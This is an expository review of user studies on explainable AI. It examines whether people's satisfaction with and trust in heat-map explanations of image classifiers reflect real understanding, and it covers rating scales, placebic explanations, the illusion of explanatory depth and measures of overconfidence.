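Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. To measure it, people say how strongly they agree, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, that the explanation:

- helps them understand how the system works
- is satisfying
- has enough detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
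- is useful for their goals
- shows them how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to

The last two statements describe abilities that a researcher can test. If someone agrees that a map shows how accurate a classifier is, the researcher can ask for an estimate of the accuracy and compare it with the true figure. The satisfaction score only combines the eight levels of agreement and does not include any such test.

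There is only weak evidence that the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers to rate explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and how phones find directions. Experts supplied the good versions, and the researchers made the bad ones sparse and partly wrong. The good versions averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. (Eight statements rated from 1 to 5 add up to 40 at most, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale.) The bad explanations also had faults that a reader could see, such as irrelevant details, whereas a heat map from a broken program can look as tidy as a faithful one.

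Trust scales work in a similar way. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reproduces eight statements from Hoffman and colleagues, including that the system's outputs are very predictable and that the user can count on it to be correct all the time. A high score can reflect misplaced trust. If a classifier is right 70% of the time, someone who strongly agrees with the second statement is mistaken. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for appropriate trust, and measuring trust repeatedly because it changes with experience. They note that people can trust a system for some tasks and distrust it for others. The scale in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) has separate items for trust and distrust.

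Some researchers ask people to rank several maps. A ranking shows which map people prefer but not whether any of them is good, because one map always comes first. People also don't always prefer the maps that help them most. In the MorphoSHAP study, most people chose that method's explanations as the most interpretable, although they had identified slightly more objects with Grad-CAM.

### Similar ratings, different performance

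In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured participants' ratings and performance in the same study and also scored the maps mathematically. They recruited graduates in information and communication technology, about half of whom had no experience with heat maps. The main analyses included 166 people. Each person saw maps from only one method, and all the maps explained the answers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

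Participants read instructions, answered three comprehension questions and worked through two examples. Anyone who failed the questions twice had to leave. Of those who remained, 96% agreed that they now understood how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier.

They then worked through 12 classes. For each one, they saw three photographs with their heat maps and estimated how often the network classified photographs of that class correctly. They also predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. At the end, they rated the maps and the network from 1 to 5.

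| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |

None of the ratings differed significantly between methods, but performance did. People shown Grad-CAM heat maps estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than both other groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than people shown LIME heat maps. Kares and colleagues had expected guided backpropagation to do best on both ratings and performance, because they thought human vision favoured edges over surfaces.

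Some of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from how the maps were displayed. Its colours were laid over a clearly visible photograph, whereas the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the guided backpropagation maps. However, all three groups also saw the original photograph above the map.

Even with Grad-CAM, people were wrong 37% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. They might have done better by always answering "right". If the network classified 75% of the photographs correctly, they would then have been wrong only 25% of the time.

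Every group saw maps, so the study cannot show that maps raised satisfaction or improved predictions. People might also have given a sham map 3.98. Each person saw only one method, which may have made it hard to rate that method as better or worse than usual. Kares and colleagues cite an earlier study by Khadivpour and colleagues in which people ranked the methods and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME.

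Guided backpropagation had the best score on four of the seven mathematical metrics, including the deletion test, and Grad-CAM on only two. Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for the classes whose maps had better scores. Often, people's estimates were better for the classes whose maps had worse scores. In the Grad-CAM and LIME groups, for example, less stable maps went with better estimates.

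One of the few metrics that worked as expected was the share of the attribution inside a box drawn around the object. In the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation groups, estimates were better when this share was higher. With only 12 classes, this may reflect another property of the photographs, such as how cluttered they were.

### Colour where the viewer expects it

People may rate a map highly because the colour falls where they would have looked themselves. Kares and colleagues told their participants to judge maps this way. Their instructions said that colour on an animal's face or distinctive markings suggested that the classifier was working well, and that colour on the background suggested that it might not be. One of the comprehension questions tested this rule.

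The instructions gave people a simple rule for using the maps, which they may have found satisfying. But the rule equates plausibility with accuracy, and would have failed for the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag.

Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, measured plausibility with 33 participants, most of whom had a basic knowledge of art history. They looked at seven artworks, each paired with two terms such as "snake" or "bridge", and marked the regions relevant to each term before seeing any heat maps. They then ranked heat maps from seven methods, all applied to CLIP, by how well the maps matched the marked regions. CLIP Surgery, a method designed for CLIP, was among the three highest-ranked methods, and Grad-CAM was among the three lowest.

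Schneider measured how far people agreed by Kendall's $W$:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $m$ people rank $n$ maps, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each map's rank total and the average total. If two people put three maps in the same order, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so $S$ is 8 and $W$ is 1. If their orders are opposite, every total is 4, so $S$ and $W$ are both 0.

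Agreement was high for the flowers in a Monet painting (0.83) and the snake in a picture of Adam and Eve (0.71). It was low for "lustful", which has no obvious location. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often wrongly marked two other women as the Virgin Mary, so a map that coloured all three women would have matched their markings whether or not CLIP had used those parts of the image.

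Schneider told participants to judge the match, so the rankings measure plausibility but cannot show that plausibility makes people satisfied. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) tested more directly how plausibility affects people's opinion of a classifier. Participants reviewed 40 photographs of cats and dogs with a simulated classifier's answers. The classifier was right 95% of the time (2 errors) for some participants and 70% of the time (12 errors) for others.

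The researchers drew the highlighted boxes by hand. Some participants saw boxes on eyes, ears and other distinguishing features, some saw boxes on the background or nondescript patches of fur, and some saw no boxes. Beforehand, 14 other people had rated how well the boxes distinguished the animals, and the researchers revised or dropped any that did not clearly fit the intended group.

Participants who saw the badly placed boxes significantly underestimated how often the classifier was right, even though they could tell cats from dogs and so could count the errors themselves. This is good evidence that plausibility affects people's opinion of a classifier, because the researchers controlled both the accuracy and the position of the boxes. However, the boxes were simpler than a heat map, and the study found that implausible highlights lowered people's opinion of the classifier, which only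 indirectly supports the idea that plausible ones raise it.

In Chu and colleagues' study of age estimates, by contrast, people hardly reacted to faulty maps. That study measured how people used the model's guesses, not how accurate they thought the model was. A strange map may lower people's opinion of a model without changing whether they follow its answers.

### Feeling that one understands

People also overrate how well they understand mechanisms that have nothing to do with AI. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about people who ask language models for advice, summarises the classic experiments by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants felt that they knew how bicycles and zips worked, but lost this confidence when they had to explain them in detail. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) also cites this research, using the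 psychologists' term.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people without technical training who received explanations of an AI system's decisions. The explanations divided credit for each decision among the features behind it, much as Shapley values do, but they were not heat maps. Participants' sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it. According to *Irresponsible Counselors*, participants also did poorly at predicting the system's decisions in new cases.

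Heat maps may encourage the illusion because nothing in them shows that information is missing. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four kinds of explanation, including lists of important features and descriptions of a model's structure. People found an explanation easiest when they understood the information it contained but not the information it left unspecified. Heat maps could easily have the same effect, although the study did not test them.

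Kares and colleagues' results are consistent with the illusion, because 96% of participants said they understood how to use the maps but more than a third of all participants' predictions were wrong. However, the study did not test for the illusion, because participants rated their understanding only before the 12 main trials. A proper test would have repeated the question afterwards to see whether their confidence had fallen. Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, which used images of cats and horses, provides some evidence against the illusion, because people who saw heat maps were no more confident in their predictions than people who did not.

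The gap may be wider among people with less experience. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites research in which novices gained less from explanations than experts but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason. Kares and colleagues tested only people with a technical education.

### Explanations without content

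An explanation can make people more willing to agree even if it tells them nothing. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they were given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher said it was because of being in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the only reason was having to make copies, which they already knew.

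Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in information technology used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed a person's age and weight because the algorithm takes them into account. The other ten were told what the app supposedly calculated from these details and how certain it was of its recommendations.

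| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the algorithm and its recommendations (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Feels that they understood how it processed the data (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The empty explanations raised the feeling of understanding as much as the real ones did, and some people followed the algorithm despite the mother's dislike of salad. The groups were very small, so even if explanations had no effect, a split as uneven as none in one group and four out of ten in another would occur about 9% of the time.

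The effect that Langer and colleagues found was strongest when people had little to lose. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the group proposed that people examine an explanation carefully only when something prompts them to. A paid participant rating a heat map of a dog picture has little reason to check whether the colours mean anything.

None of this research involved heat maps. The closest heat-map equivalent of an empty explanation is a sham map, but most researchers who used sham maps measured people's decisions rather than their satisfaction.

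Empty explanations do not always make people more likely to follow an AI's predictions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some people saw plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI had made its prediction. Fewer of them followed the AI's predictions than in the group that saw no explanation.

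### From "where" to "why" and "right"

A coloured region shows where the evidence was, but people may treat it as a reason. *EUCA* (2021), a study of how people without technical training use explanations, found that participants thought lists of important features could answer "how" and "why" questions. One participant saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in a health prediction, and decided to change their diet instead of going to the gym. The list showed what had affected the prediction, not what would improve anyone's health. Viewers of heat maps make the same kind of mistake when they assume that changing a coloured area would change the class score.

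People may also treat colour on the object as a sign that the answer is right. In Kim and colleagues' tests with Grad-CAM, participants accepted about two thirds of the classifier's wrong answers about birds. How much colour on the animal should reassure them depends on how often it also appears when the answer is wrong. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, and the colour falls on the animal for a share $a$ of the right answers and $b$ of the wrong ones, then

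$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{colour on the animal}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier of dog breeds is right 80% of the time, and its heat maps mark the dog for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Someone who sees the dog marked should raise the probability that the answer is right from 80% to only 82%. If the map marks the background instead, they should lower it to 67%.

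A plausible map is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is right if the classifier also looks at the animal when it makes mistakes, as it does when it confuses two breeds. In this example, an implausible map is stronger evidence that the classifier is wrong, so Nourani and colleagues' participants might have been sensible to mark down a real classifier for badly placed highlights. They were mistaken to do so in the study, because the boxes were unrelated to the accuracy.

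### Statements that are easy to agree with

Some of the reported satisfaction may come from the questionnaire itself. The draft by Hoffman and colleagues contained a ninth statement, the only negative one, which said that the explanation included irrelevant details. They dropped it because many people found it confusing. The remaining statements are all positive, so someone who tends to agree with any statement gets a high score.

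Small differences in wording can also make scores hard to compare. One of Kares and colleagues' satisfaction items stated that the maps were useful for evaluating the classifier, while one of their trust items stated that the participant would trust the maps completely, which is much harder to agree with. The higher score for satisfaction (3.98, compared with 3.35 for trust) therefore does not show that people liked the maps more than they trusted them.

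Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that satisfying explanations help people understand a system better, and that this leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They recommended measuring satisfaction, understanding, trust and performance separately. A study that reports only satisfaction has not tested whether the explanations improved the other three.

### When a high rating is fair, and when trust falls

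A high rating can also be reasonable. Hoffman and colleagues argue that what counts as an explanation depends on what a person needs to know. If a developer only needs to know where the evidence was, a faithful map may be a sufficient explanation. But such a rating does not prove that the developer knows how the classifier will respond to other photographs.

Explanations also raise trust less reliably than the experiments with empty explanations suggest. Kares and colleagues cite a review by Rong and colleagues in which only about half of the studies found that explanations increased trust compared with no explanation or a random one. The review also covered explanations other than heat maps.

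*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of a program that searches for good settings. Among 213 people, trust was higher with explanations than without, and it did not differ significantly between pictures, rules and sentences. But the explanations did not raise people's ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was.

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised people's reported trust. They lowered it for the best of three classifiers, which was 97% accurate. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, low-fidelity explanations lowered trust, while high-fidelity ones had no significant effect. Even a faithful explanation can look odd, because classifiers learn statistical patterns and people expect causes.

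People have also trusted faulty classifiers less when shown heat maps, both in the study of wolves and huskies and in Adebayo and colleagues' second user study. But trust ratings can be higher for less accurate networks, as when graduate students gave higher ratings to those networks' smoother maps.

### Presenting maps without making people overconfident

To find out whether a presentation prevents overconfidence, researchers can ask people how sure they are of each prediction and compare this with how often they are right:

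$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{average confidence} - \text{share of correct predictions}$$

If people were 80% sure on average and right 63% of the time, their overconfidence would be 17 percentage points. Studies should also report the share of correct predictions, since a presentation could reduce overconfidence just by making everyone less sure.

Researchers have tested few presentations of heat maps in this way, and the results are modest. Adebayo and colleagues warned people about misleading cues, but the warning did not change the median rating among those with SmoothGrad maps. Yang and colleagues showed examples beside the map, which made people expect more errors even when the classifier was right. Kares and colleagues used a comprehension check, and people still made many wrong predictions. The check may have helped somewhat, but there was no group without it for comparison.

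*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites research on other kinds of explanation in which people benefited from a simple explanation first and more detail later. Letting people explore such explanations interactively has had mixed effects on their understanding.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes listing what an explanation leaves unspecified and adding a second explanation to fill the gap. For a heat map of a horse, the second explanation could be class scores for the same photograph with the colour removed, the background replaced or the tag covered. The viewer would then see which changes affected the classifier's answer as well as where the evidence was.

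Chromik and colleagues' results suggest a simpler approach, having people apply what they think they have learned. A researcher could ask viewers to rate their understanding of a classifier after seeing its maps, have them predict its answers for ten new photographs, show them what it actually answered and ask for the rating again. A large drop would mean that viewers had overestimated their understanding at first. Eiband and colleagues also recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones, which for heat maps means collecting the same ratings from people who see sham maps.
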